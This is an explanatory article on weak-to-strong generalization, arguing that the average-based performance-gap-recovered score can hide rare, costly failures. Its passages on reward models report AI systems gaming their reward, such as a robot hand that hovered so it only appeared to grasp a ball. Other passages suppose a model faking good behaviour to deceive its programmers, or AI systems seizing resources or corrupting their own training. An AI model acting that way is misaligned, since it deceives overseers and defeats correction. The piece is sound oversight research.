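# Average Recovery Scores and Worst-Case Failure in Weak-to-Strong Evaluation

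## How weak-to-strong experiments are scored

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when an AI model learns a task from the answers of a less capable model and ends up outperforming it. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect people to face when training and overseeing AI systems whose work they cannot properly judge. Experiments usually report one number, performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the stronger model's advantage that remains after training on the weaker model's flawed answers. PGR is calculated from average accuracy on a set of test questions, so its usefulness depends on what the model is for. A model can answer nearly every question correctly and still fail on the few inputs where failure has serious consequences.

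### Why people may become the weaker party

Companies train AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced weak-to-strong experiments, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

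In 2023 that was a thought experiment, but by late 2026 mathematicians had met something close to it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, objected that there is far too little human attention to sort the valuable results from the rest. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis the following month was a more extreme case. According to Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, the AI-written draft ran to 250,000 pages, and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who obtained the result with the company's model Claude, released a four-page brief but not the draft. Checking is also easier in mathematics than in software, because a proof-checking program can verify a formal proof without anyone having to understand it, while no comparable program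 can verify that a large piece of software does what its user meant.

People in this position are weak supervisors. Their judgements carry information, but some are wrong. Burns and colleagues describe a weak supervisor's errors as "instance-dependent", meaning that the chance of a mistake depends on the input. They consider such errors much harder to deal with than mislabelling spread evenly over the data.

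### A small model in the place of the human

In 2023 nobody could run the real experiment, because broadly superhuman models did not exist. Burns and colleagues therefore moved everything down a level, with a small language model in the human's role and a large one in the role of the superhuman system. In the pairing that OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's own summary, puts first, a model at the level of GPT-2 (released in 2019) supervises GPT-4. The conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), lays out three training runs, which work for any task with known answers:

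1. **Weak supervisor.** The researchers take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it, that is, continue its training on one particular task, using correct labels. For the language tasks they spend half of the dataset on this. The small model then predicts the answers for the other half, and these predictions, some of them wrong, become the weak labels.
2. **Strong student.** They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This run includes no correct labels, and nothing marks the wrong ones. In the language tasks the weak labels are probabilities, though, so the supervisor's degree of doubt does reach the student.
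3. **Strong ceiling.** They fine-tune the same large pretrained model on correct labels. The result stands for what the large model can do on the task when the teaching is sound.

All three models then answer the same test questions, none of which were used in training, and the researchers check their answers against the correct ones.

A student that perfectly fit unlimited weak labels would reproduce its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, so it isn't obvious that the student should do better. The reason to hope it can is that pretraining has already given the large model most of the relevant ability. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked for, so the weak labels would only have to bring out an existing ability.

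Theorists have since used much simpler models to look for the mechanisms behind weak-to-strong generalization. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analysed linear regression and found that the student can reduce noise that the supervisor picked up during its own training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to the limited number of weak labels, which in its first setting prevents the student from reproducing the supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues also measured how much real students copy their supervisors' particular mistakes.

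### Performance gap recovered

The three runs yield three accuracies, and PGR combines them:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has gained 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that answered 60% correctly would have a PGR of 0, and one that answered 90% correctly would have a PGR of 1. The student with a PGR of 0.5 still gets 25% of the questions wrong, compared with 10% for the ceiling.

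Burns and colleagues ran a side experiment on images that shows the effect of the division. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students were two more modern vision models, and the researchers trained only a final layer of each.

| Student model | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Points gained over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 57.8% |
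| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 41.5% |

The second student is the better classifier and gained nearly twice as many points, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. PGR measures the share of the available improvement that the weak labels brought out, so judging how good the resulting model is requires looking at its accuracy.

The ratio is also hard to interpret when the supervisor and ceiling have similar accuracy. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models, which predict the response people will prefer. In one setting, their reported figures imply a gap of only about a quarter of a percentage point between supervisor and ceiling. A student 0.45 points above its supervisor had a PGR of 173%, while a student trained with a different method, 3.42 points below the supervisor, had a PGR of about −1,315%. These percentages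 mean little without the accuracies, so Le and colleagues also report the gain in percentage points.

Some papers compute PGR from errors instead of accuracies. Wu and colleagues use squared error. The numerator is the supervisor's error minus the student's, and the denominator is the supervisor's error minus the ceiling's. When the error is the share of wrong answers, both versions give the same number.

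### What the original experiments found

The results of Burns and colleagues are no longer current, but they shaped later work. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

The first group of tasks consisted of 22 standard natural language processing (NLP) datasets, including ones on ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers converted each dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the test sets so that random guessing would score 50%. With plain fine-tuning on weak labels, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when they were far larger than their weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. These figures are medians across the datasets, calculated from accuracies averaged over test questions.

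In the chess task, models had to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as student size increased, whereas in the language tasks it rose.

In the last setting, the students were reward models trained on the data used for ChatGPT's reward models. This setting is the closest to alignment practice, since RLHF trains an assistant to score well on a reward model. It also gave the worst results. Students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman models.

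The paper's best-known number comes from changing the training objective to use an auxiliary confidence loss. Instead of training the student on the weak label alone, this loss uses a weighted mix of the weak label and the student's own current prediction, with that prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight on the student's prediction rises to 0.75 for the largest students. At that weight, if the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student's rounded prediction is "no", the target probability of "yes" is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training favours the student's answer over the supervisor's.

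With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 under a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and on some datasets it made little difference or reduced performance.

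The rounding step also relies on the researchers' knowledge that the classes were balanced. They set the cut-off so that exactly half of the examples in each training batch count as "yes". They note that for unbalanced data, one would have to estimate the right proportion from the supervisor's predictions. In their trials, confidence losses gave poor results when one class was much rarer than the other. A safety classifier that looks for rare dangerous cases would face that kind of imbalance.

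In chess, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises the next, and so on up to the full-sized student. This improved PGR, especially for the larger students. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to continue ChatGPT conversations, with the human ratings removed, and this raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20%. No single method worked in all settings.

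### What the score is good for

PGR suits the quick, varied experiments that Burns and colleagues wanted to make possible. According to the 2023 version of their paper, the setup works with any pair of models and any task of interest, and it needs no human labellers, so researchers can test new ideas quickly. Such research produces many results that are hard to compare in raw form. A five-point gain in accuracy may be nearly all that was possible with one pair of models but only a small part of it with another. PGR puts both results on one scale by dividing each gain by the performance gap for that pair. A researcher can then plot a method's PGR against model size to see whether it holds up as the gap between student and supervisor grows.

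Researchers still use PGR. Wu and colleagues used it to measure the quality of weak-to-strong generalization in a paper at a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Le and colleagues also used three other measures, two of them new, but kept PGR so that their results could be compared with earlier work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues made PGR the score that a team of AI agents at Anthropic had to raise.

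### Correct labels exist only in the experiment

Every part of PGR depends on an answer key. The researchers have one because they chose tasks that people have already solved, such as science questions with known answers. They withhold the correct labels from the student's training, but use them to train the ceiling and to mark all three models. In the situation that the experiment imitates, there is no answer key. Human judgements are the best labels available, so no one can train a ceiling on anything better, or count how often the student or the human is right on questions that humans cannot judge. PGR therefore cannot be computed for a superhuman model supervised by people. It can only help researchers choose a training method in advance, on tasks with known answers, in the hope that the method will also work for superhuman models.

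Even in experiments, access to the correct labels can inflate a method's score. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, so to limit this effect they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until late in the project. They also found that, on the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the correct labels peaked gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than stopping by the weak labels. They called using the correct labels this way cheating and did not count it as a method.

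The imitation is inexact in other ways, and Burns and colleagues expected at least two of them to make their results too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they would copy a human supervisor, errors included, more easily than GPT-4 copied a small language model. The large models had also seen many of the test tasks in some form during pretraining, for example in questions on internet forums, and abilities that don't appear in human text may be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly tested this second concern, because the DINO models had learned from pictures without any labels. The students in that experiment still recovered between about 40% and 60% of the gap. Burns and colleagues wrote that alignment methods would need to be extremely reliable for high-stakes uses, and that strong benchmark performance alone would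 not establish this reliability.

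## How a high score can hide failures on a few inputs

PGR compares three averages, and an average can stay high even when performance collapses on a small part of the test set. Researchers can calculate how large a collapse a high score can hide by splitting the test set into groups. A group is any set of inputs that they choose in advance, such as the questions on one topic or in one language.

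### Overall PGR as a weighted average

For each group, let p be its share of the test inputs, and let W, S and C be the accuracies of the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling on that group. A model's overall accuracy is the sum, over all groups, of p times its accuracy in the group. With these sums in place of the overall accuracies, and with Σ meaning "add up over all groups", the formula becomes:

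PGR = Σ p(S − W) / Σ p(C − W)

Each group also has a PGR of its own, (S − W) / (C − W), called its group PGR. Since S − W equals the group PGR times C − W, another way to write the formula is:

PGR = Σ [p(C − W) × group PGR] / Σ p(C − W)

Overall PGR is a weighted average of the group PGRs. A group's weight is its share of the inputs times its supervisor-to-ceiling gap, divided by the sum of these products over all groups. A small group has little weight unless its gap is very large. The weights don't depend on how serious a mistake is.

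### A student that fails on one input in a hundred

Suppose the models review changes to a company's software and answer "safe" or "unsafe". Routine changes make up 99% of the inputs, and the other 1% affect the code that handles passwords.

| Inputs | Share | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (routine changes) | 99% | 70% | 88% | 90% | 0.90 | 97.5% |
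| Rare (password code) | 1% | 40% | 10% | 90% | −0.60 | 2.5% |
| All | 100% | 69.7% | 87.2% | 90% | 0.86 | 100% |

On the common inputs, the student gains 18 points of a 20-point gap, for a group PGR of 0.90. On the rare inputs, the gap is 50 points and the student falls 30 points below its supervisor, for a group PGR of −0.60. Each group's weight is proportional to its share of the inputs times its gap, which is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 for the common inputs and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for the rare ones. Overall PGR is therefore 0.975 × 0.90 + 0.025 × (−0.60), or about 0.86, and the experiment would look successful in a paper that reported only this number.

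These numbers are hypothetical, but they could arise if a student learns whichever answer its supervisor gives most often for each kind of input. The student would then correct scattered mistakes on inputs where the supervisor is usually right, but it would be wrong almost every time on inputs where the supervisor is usually wrong, such as the password code.

Even a complete failure on the rare inputs would lower the score only slightly. A student with 88% accuracy on the common inputs and 90% on the rare ones has a PGR of 0.902. If it got every rare input wrong, its PGR would be 0.858, a drop of about 0.04. In the original language experiments, the choice of stopping point changed PGR by more than twice as much.

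A small improvement elsewhere can more than make up for such a loss. For example, one student might score 88% on the common inputs and 90% on the rare ones, while another scores 89% and 0%. The second has the higher PGR, 0.907 against 0.902, even though it misjudges every change to the password code.

A failure on one group of inputs lowers PGR by the group's share of all inputs times the accuracy lost there, divided by the overall accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling. Here that is 0.9 points of accuracy divided by 20.3, or about 4 points of PGR. If the overall gap were only 5 points, the same failure would lower PGR by 18 points, and someone would probably notice it. Failures are therefore easier to miss when the gap is large, and weak-to-strong research is mainly about large gaps.

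A high PGR limits how many inputs a hidden failure can affect. The student's distance from the ceiling is (1 − PGR) times the overall gap. Anthropic reported a PGR of 0.97 for its AI agents' work in 2026, against 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods. If the gap were 20 points, a PGR of 0.97 would put the student 0.6 points below the ceiling. A student that matched the ceiling everywhere else could then be failing completely on only about 0.6% of the inputs, or somewhat more if it beat the ceiling in places. Those failures could be on any of the inputs.

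### When some mistakes cost more

Accuracy treats every mistake alike. In the software example, suppose that a wrong judgement about the password code does 1,000 times as much damage as a wrong judgement about a routine change. For every 10,000 inputs, the three models then produce these errors and costs, with one common error as the unit of cost:

| Model | Common errors | Rare errors | All errors | Total cost |
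|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 2,970 | 60 | 3,030 | 62,970 |
| Student | 1,188 | 90 | 1,278 | 91,188 |
| Ceiling | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,990 |

PGR calculated from the error counts is (3,030 − 1,278) / (3,030 − 1,000), which is 0.86 as before. The same calculation with costs gives (62,970 − 91,188) / (62,970 − 10,990), or about −0.54. The student makes fewer than half as many mistakes as its supervisor, but its mistakes cost 45% more in total. A company facing these costs would do better to keep the weak supervisor.

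Weighting errors by their severity is a small change to the versions of PGR that use errors instead of accuracies. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper on weak-to-strong generalization, uses expected loss, and a loss can be larger for some mistakes than for others. The weighted average multiplies each group's weight by the loss for an error in that group. The rare inputs then have about 96% of the weight instead of 2.5%.

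Someone has to decide how much worse a rare error is than a common one, and the factor of 1,000 is arbitrary. But the student makes 1,782 fewer common errors than its supervisor and 30 more rare ones, so it does more harm overall whenever a rare error is more than about 59 times as harmful as a common one. People who couldn't agree on an exact factor might still agree on whether it is above 59.

All of this assumes that the researchers know which groups to look at. If they don't, they could measure the average error on the worst 1% of inputs. They also need enough examples of the rare kind, since a test set of 1,000 inputs would contain only about ten.

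### Groups with no gap to recover

Reporting a PGR for every group doesn't always reveal these failures, because a group's PGR is undefined when the gap between its supervisor and ceiling is zero. Suppose the supervisor and the ceiling both judge 90% of the password changes correctly, while the student judges only 10% correctly. The student's losses still count in the numerator of overall PGR, which is (17.82 − 0.8) / 19.8, or 0.86 again. This failure is arguably worse than the original one, because the student has lost an ability that even its weak supervisor had. Reporting the group's accuracies in percentage points would make the loss clear.

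If the ceiling is worse than the supervisor on some group, the gap is negative and the group PGR becomes misleading. With the supervisor at 60%, the ceiling at 50% and the student at 40%, the group PGR is −20 / −10, or 2, which looks like a great success. The group's weight in the overall average is also negative, so the student's losses still correctly lower overall PGR. But "weighted average" is then a loose term, since some weights are below zero and others can exceed 1. Such cases are plausible, because accuracy eventually fell as models grew in some of the datasets that Burns and colleagues used, even with correct labels.

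An overall PGR can also hide the extreme values that PGR takes when a gap is close to zero. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used a version of PGR in a different kind of experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could still recover the right answers. They measured performance on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a dataset about book authors, the floor and the ceiling were both 0.64 after rounding, and one probing method had a PGR of −14.59, although its overall PGR was 0.54.

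Those two numbers are compatible because Mallen and colleagues averaged the raw scores across datasets before calculating the ratio, which in effect weights each dataset by its gap. A plain mean of the same method's eleven dataset PGRs would be about −1.5. Their choice is sensible, since a huge negative ratio over a tiny gap is mostly noise. But a real failure on a dataset with a tiny gap would also barely affect the overall figure.

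The research group EleutherAI ran into the problem when it replicated the weak-to-strong experiments with openly available models. On four datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, so EleutherAI left those datasets out of its other results. That is reasonable when measuring how much ability a student recovers, but the datasets would be worth keeping in a study of reliability.

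### Equal scores, different mistakes

PGR depends on the student's net gain, which is the number of supervisor mistakes it corrects minus the number of new mistakes it makes where the supervisor was right. Two students with the same net gain get the same score, even if one makes many more new mistakes than the other.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which the supervisor answers 60 correctly and the ceiling model answers 90. Student A corrects 15 of the supervisor's 40 mistakes and makes no new ones. Student B corrects all 40 but makes 25 new ones. Both answer 75 questions correctly, so both have a PGR of 0.5, but A misses only questions the supervisor also got wrong, while B misses only questions the supervisor got right. If the supervisor is a person who knows her own weak spots, A is much easier to work with because she knows where to check its answers. B fails on questions where she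 would have had no reason for doubt.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models with 50% accuracy can likewise fail on completely different inputs. They start from an existing measure called error consistency, which can tell A and B apart. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and compares it with the share to be expected by chance from their accuracies:

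error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Student A and the supervisor are both right on 60 questions and both wrong on 25, so the observed share is 0.85. The expected share is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55, which gives an error consistency of about 0.67. For student B and the supervisor, the observed share is only 0.35, and error consistency is about −0.44. Calculating error consistency requires each model's answer to each question. Researchers already have these answers but often don't publish them, and Goel and colleagues ask that they release them alongside benchmark scores. Other people could then also calculate accuracy for groups that the original researchers didn't consider.

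Opposite errors can cancel in other scores too. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) looks at methods for undoing benchmark contamination, which inflates a model's scores because it saw the test questions during training. If a method leaves performance too high on half of the questions and equally too low on the other half, the average gap to a clean model is zero, even though performance isn't back to its proper level on any question.

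### Medians and balanced classes

The headline results of Burns and colleagues for language tasks are medians across 22 datasets, which adds another layer of averaging. The median of 22 values is the midpoint between the 11th and the 12th, so PGR on the ten worst datasets could have been arbitrarily low without changing the median.

Reinforcement learning researchers commonly score game-playing programs on a scale much like PGR, with 0 for random play and 1 for an average human. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues criticised the median because scores of zero on nearly half of the games leave it unchanged. A few games with extreme scores can also dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommended averaging the middle half of the results instead, which makes comparisons more stable but leaves out the worst quarter.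 To show variation across tasks, they recommended plotting the whole distribution of scores.

A recent case shows how far the median and mean can diverge. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, had the model Claude Opus 5 build simple alternatives to published deep learning methods for 36 scientific tasks. They scored each alternative on a linear scale where a trivial predictor gets 0% and the published method gets 100%. The median was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. These figures exclude the 23 of 180 attempts that produced nothing to score. Counting those attempts as zeros lowers the mean to 79.6%, but the median stays at 95.5%.

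The best-known weak-to-strong result, the PGR of nearly 80% with the confidence loss, is also a median, so it could be high even though the method did harm on some datasets. Burns and colleagues plot the results for every dataset, but for confidentiality they replaced the names with numbers in random order, so readers can't tell whether a dataset where the method did harm was about ethics or the sentiment of tweets. In EleutherAI's replication, which used much smaller models, the confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the other five would matter a great deal to anyone whose task resembled them.

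Balancing the classes has a more mixed effect. When one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, Burns and colleagues randomly dropped examples with that answer until both were equally common. This guards against one kind of concentrated failure, in which the student gets a rare class wrong. For example, a safety classifier might receive inputs of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, with a supervisor that is right 99% of the time and a ceiling that is right 99.95% of the time. A student that calls everything safe is right 99.9% of the time and has a PGR of 0.95. On a balanced test set, the same student would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

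Accuracy on a balanced test set is a poor guide to performance at natural frequencies. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of safe inputs loses only 2.5 points of accuracy on a balanced set. If about one input in 1,000 is dangerous in practice, the same classifier would raise about 50 false alarms for every dangerous input. Balancing also doesn't correct for kinds of input that are rare within a class. If 1% of the safe inputs are of some unusual kind, about 1% still will be after researchers drop half of the safe inputs at random.

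### Whether such failures occur

The arithmetic shows that a student can have a high PGR and still fail on a few inputs, but it is no evidence that any particular student has done so. A student with a PGR of 0.86 could equally be slightly worse than the ceiling on every input.

In other settings, trained models sometimes have good average scores but fail badly on some inputs. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares two fake-news detectors with average accuracies of 91.58% and 91.63%. The first scored 86.96% in its weakest subject area, and the second scored 89.66% in its weakest. A third detector averaged 88.65%, with 97.37% on military news and 75% on science. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in networks that learned to predict probabilities in an artificial board task. Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits, far below the researchers' pass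 mark of 0.01. On specially constructed test cases, however, the predicted probabilities were off by as much as 0.25, more than twelve times the pass mark for that test. A simple predictor that used only the board had a smaller maximum error, 0.188.

The chess experiments of Burns and colleagues come closer to weak-to-strong training. In a side study, they fine-tuned models on only easy puzzles, with correct labels. Average accuracy over all test puzzles improved, but on the hardest puzzles, those rated above 2,000, the models did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse. Because the labels were correct, this result can't show what effect a supervisor's mistakes would have. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) directly investigated whether training on weak labels has similar effects on small groups in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*

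## When average performance is enough and when it is not

How much a few bad failures matter depends on what people use the model for. A program that sorts holiday photos can fail badly on one in a hundred without much harm to its owner, but one wrong command from a program that controls a chemical plant might cause an explosion. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described conditions under which average performance is enough and a mathematical target for it.

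### Low stakes

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI system's decisions, and care instead about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do irreversible harm. For the stakes to be low, AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or to seize resources from people, because it might then be too late to retrain them.

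Christiano argues that under these conditions, developers don't have to foresee difficult inputs and can instead train the model on the inputs that turn up in practice. When the inputs change, the model may do badly until developers retrain it on the new ones. Its mistakes in the meantime are tolerable because no small group of decisions has a large effect.

The target compares the model with one that makes aligned decisions throughout. The total value lost should be no more than about:

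ρk√T

Christiano writes the target as O(ρk√T), where ρ (rho) is the largest loss that one decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, and T is the number of decisions. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The delay is counted in decisions, so a model making its 500th decision with a delay of 100 has learned from the first 400.

Because of the square root, the permitted loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions. Suppose each decision is worth $1, a wrong one loses at most that dollar, the delay is 100 decisions, and the constant is 1. The permitted loss over a million decisions is then 100 × √1,000,000, or $100,000, which is 10% of the total value. Over 100 million decisions it is $1 million, or 1% of the total.

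If one decision could destroy the $1 million at stake in the first case, ρ would be $1 million and the permitted loss would be $100 billion. A model that lost everything on its first day would meet that target. Christiano therefore considers the target meaningful only when ρk, the damage AI systems can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

The target comes from online learning, the theory of models that keep learning while in use. Let U(d) be the value people can expect if the model makes decision d now and only aligned decisions afterwards. The total loss is then a sum with one term for each decision:

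total loss = Σ [U(aligned decision) − U(actual decision)]

The terms add up correctly because each step begins with the value left after the previous actual decision. Theorists have proved that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a model in many small steps, keeps such a sum within a limit of this form if the loss function is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. Neural networks' loss functions aren't convex, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano expects a similar result to hold anyway, partly because any difficulty in finding the best model should hold back aligned and unaligned models alike, but he says he would change his mind if there were experimental evidence against it.

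### Why low stakes don't always justify PGR

Christiano's target is the total harm from mistakes, whereas PGR normally counts every mistake equally. As in the earlier software example, a student with a high PGR can therefore do more harm than its supervisor, even at low stakes.

His argument also assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the developers can calculate how good each decision was. He acknowledges nobody can do this in practice, since the effects of some decisions take years to appear. Weak supervision is even further from that ideal. If a supervisor misjudges a whole kind of input, retraining on more of its labels teaches the model the same mistake again, and the delay k never ends because nobody notices anything to correct. One reader of Christiano's proposal observed that retraining spares the model from generalising to new situations only because the training signal has to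 generalise instead.

Christiano thinks low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still gradually ruin this world if people couldn't understand what each step was for. He considers low-stakes alignment roughly half of the alignment problem and handling catastrophes the other half. He chose to work on low-stakes alignment first because it was easier to define.

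Average accuracy is a reasonable guide when mistakes do about the same amount of harm and someone finds and corrects them quickly. A spam filter comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since its users see many of its mistakes and can report them. A model that reviews security-critical code does not meet them, because a flaw it misses may stay hidden until an attacker finds it.

### When the test doesn't resemble real use

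Average performance on test inputs predicts performance in use only if the two sets of inputs are similar, and people who think about security have several reasons to doubt that they will be. Conditions change, so a kind of input that was rare in the test may become common. An opponent can look for inputs on which the model fails and send only those. Training an assistant to score well on a reward model has much the same effect, because it reinforces any answer that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model gives one answer in 1,000 a very high score that the answer doesn't deserve. This hardly affects average accuracy, but if a procedure generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is about a 63% chance that the 1,000 include at least one such answer.

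The software example, in which the student had a PGR of 0.86, also shows how much the same student's PGR depends on the mix of inputs. Changes to the password code made up 1% of the inputs. If they made up 37.5%, the student would be no better than its weak supervisor and its PGR would be 0. If an attacker submitted only such changes, its PGR would be −0.60 and its accuracy would be 10% instead of 87.2%.

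In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise text, using a reward model to score the summaries. The further they let a model move from its starting point, the higher its summaries scored. Human judges liked the summaries more at first and then less and less. The most heavily optimised ones contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Burns and colleagues didn't include this stage of training in their experiments. They list as an open problem whether a reward model with a high PGR would remain reliable when another model is trained against it.

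Developers can try to find bad inputs first and train on them (adversarial training). They can also retrain after a failure, as Christiano suggests. Retraining is a good answer to all of these problems as long as the damage in the meantime is small, so the security-minded objection applies mainly to high-stakes uses.

### Random noise and systematic error

The flaws that training can exploit in a reward model depend on the mistakes people make when they rate answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute publishes a list by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues in item 20 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best model of their ratings must then predict those errors, including mistakenly high scores. In his view, a system that perfectly learned and maximised such ratings would kill the people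 who gave them.

In 2017, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI encountered a harmless example of a predictable error when they used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. Additional raters watching through the same camera would probably have made the same mistake.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, contains a reply to the argument about raters. It comes from Simplicia, an optimist who keeps asking for evidence as she debates Doomimir, whose views are much like Yudkowsky's. She points out that neural networks can learn well from data in which most of the labels are wrong, and asks why biased human ratings shouldn't cause "a small performance reduction, rather than … death". Simplicia isn't sure that the evidence applies to this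 case, and the dialogue breaks off before Doomimir answers.

Her evidence comes from image classification experiments in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which added randomly labelled examples to correctly labelled datasets. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. At 100 to one, only about 11% of the labels were correct, compared with 10% for pure guessing, yet the best network classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

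The correct label can be the most common one even when most labels are wrong. Simplicia mentions a case with 20 random labels for every correct one. On average, the random labels include each of the ten digits twice, so the correct digit has three of the 21 labels and each wrong digit has two. According to Rolnick and colleagues, the wrong labels push the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels adds up. The network needs more correct labels as the ratio of random to correct labels rises. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 at a ratio of ten to one and about 10,000 at 50 to one.

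Rolnick and colleagues also tested label noise in which some wrong digits were more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to its earlier level as long as the correct digit remained the most common label by a small margin. When one wrong digit became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell to roughly 50%, about what the network would get by choosing between the two at random.

In all of these experiments, label errors could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on how that digit was drawn. Yudkowsky is worried about errors that do depend on the particular input. For example, a person labelling digits might read every 1 with a long upstroke as a 7. The most common label for those images would then be 7, and more data would only increase the probability the network assigns to that wrong answer.

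Two sets of labels that are both 90% correct can produce very different models. If the mistakes are random, a model with enough data can learn to be right almost always. If the raters always get certain kinds of question wrong, and those make up a tenth of the total, a model that learns their usual answers will get those questions wrong too.

Simplicia's evidence therefore narrows Yudkowsky's claim but doesn't refute it. If the evidence carries over to human ratings at all, it suggests that a network learns the answer its teachers give most often, right or wrong. One critic of item 20 pointed out that mislabelling a large minority of some kind of input is also a regular, describable error. But if raters misjudge 30% of such inputs, with nothing to distinguish the ones they get wrong, a network with enough data should still prefer the right answer. On yes-or-no questions, it should prefer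 the wrong answer only if raters misjudge more than half of those inputs.

Burns and colleagues share Yudkowsky's worry that a student could learn to imitate its supervisor's systematic errors if they are easy to learn. They compare their setup to correcting for bias in a dataset, but consider it harder because the bias isn't known in advance. Their students didn't copy every error, though, and larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

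Simplicia's "small performance reduction" also describes an average. A student that is wrong about a tenth of all questions has lost only 10 points of accuracy. This would end in disaster only if something steered the system towards the questions it gets wrong and mistakes there were irreversible. Training against human ratings could steer it that way. Whether people would get a chance to correct the mistakes is a separate dispute.

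### Whether failures grow gradually

Yudkowsky thinks people have to align a dangerously capable AI system on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. In his view, alignment training has to happen while a system is still too weak to be dangerous, and its effects then have to carry over to a very different situation. He expects some problems to appear only once a system is dangerously capable. For example, a system might not fake good behavior until it is clever enough to deceive its programmers. Still, he writes that he would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

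Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, disagrees. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, his response to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Barak argues that AI capabilities have grown continuously and that failures will too. Many failures lie between a model leaking private data and a model killing everyone, and developers will see these and learn which alignment methods keep working as models improve. He also expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually between model generations, so that people can detect it in time. Barak doesn't rule out catastrophe, since people might explain the warnings away, but he writes that humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

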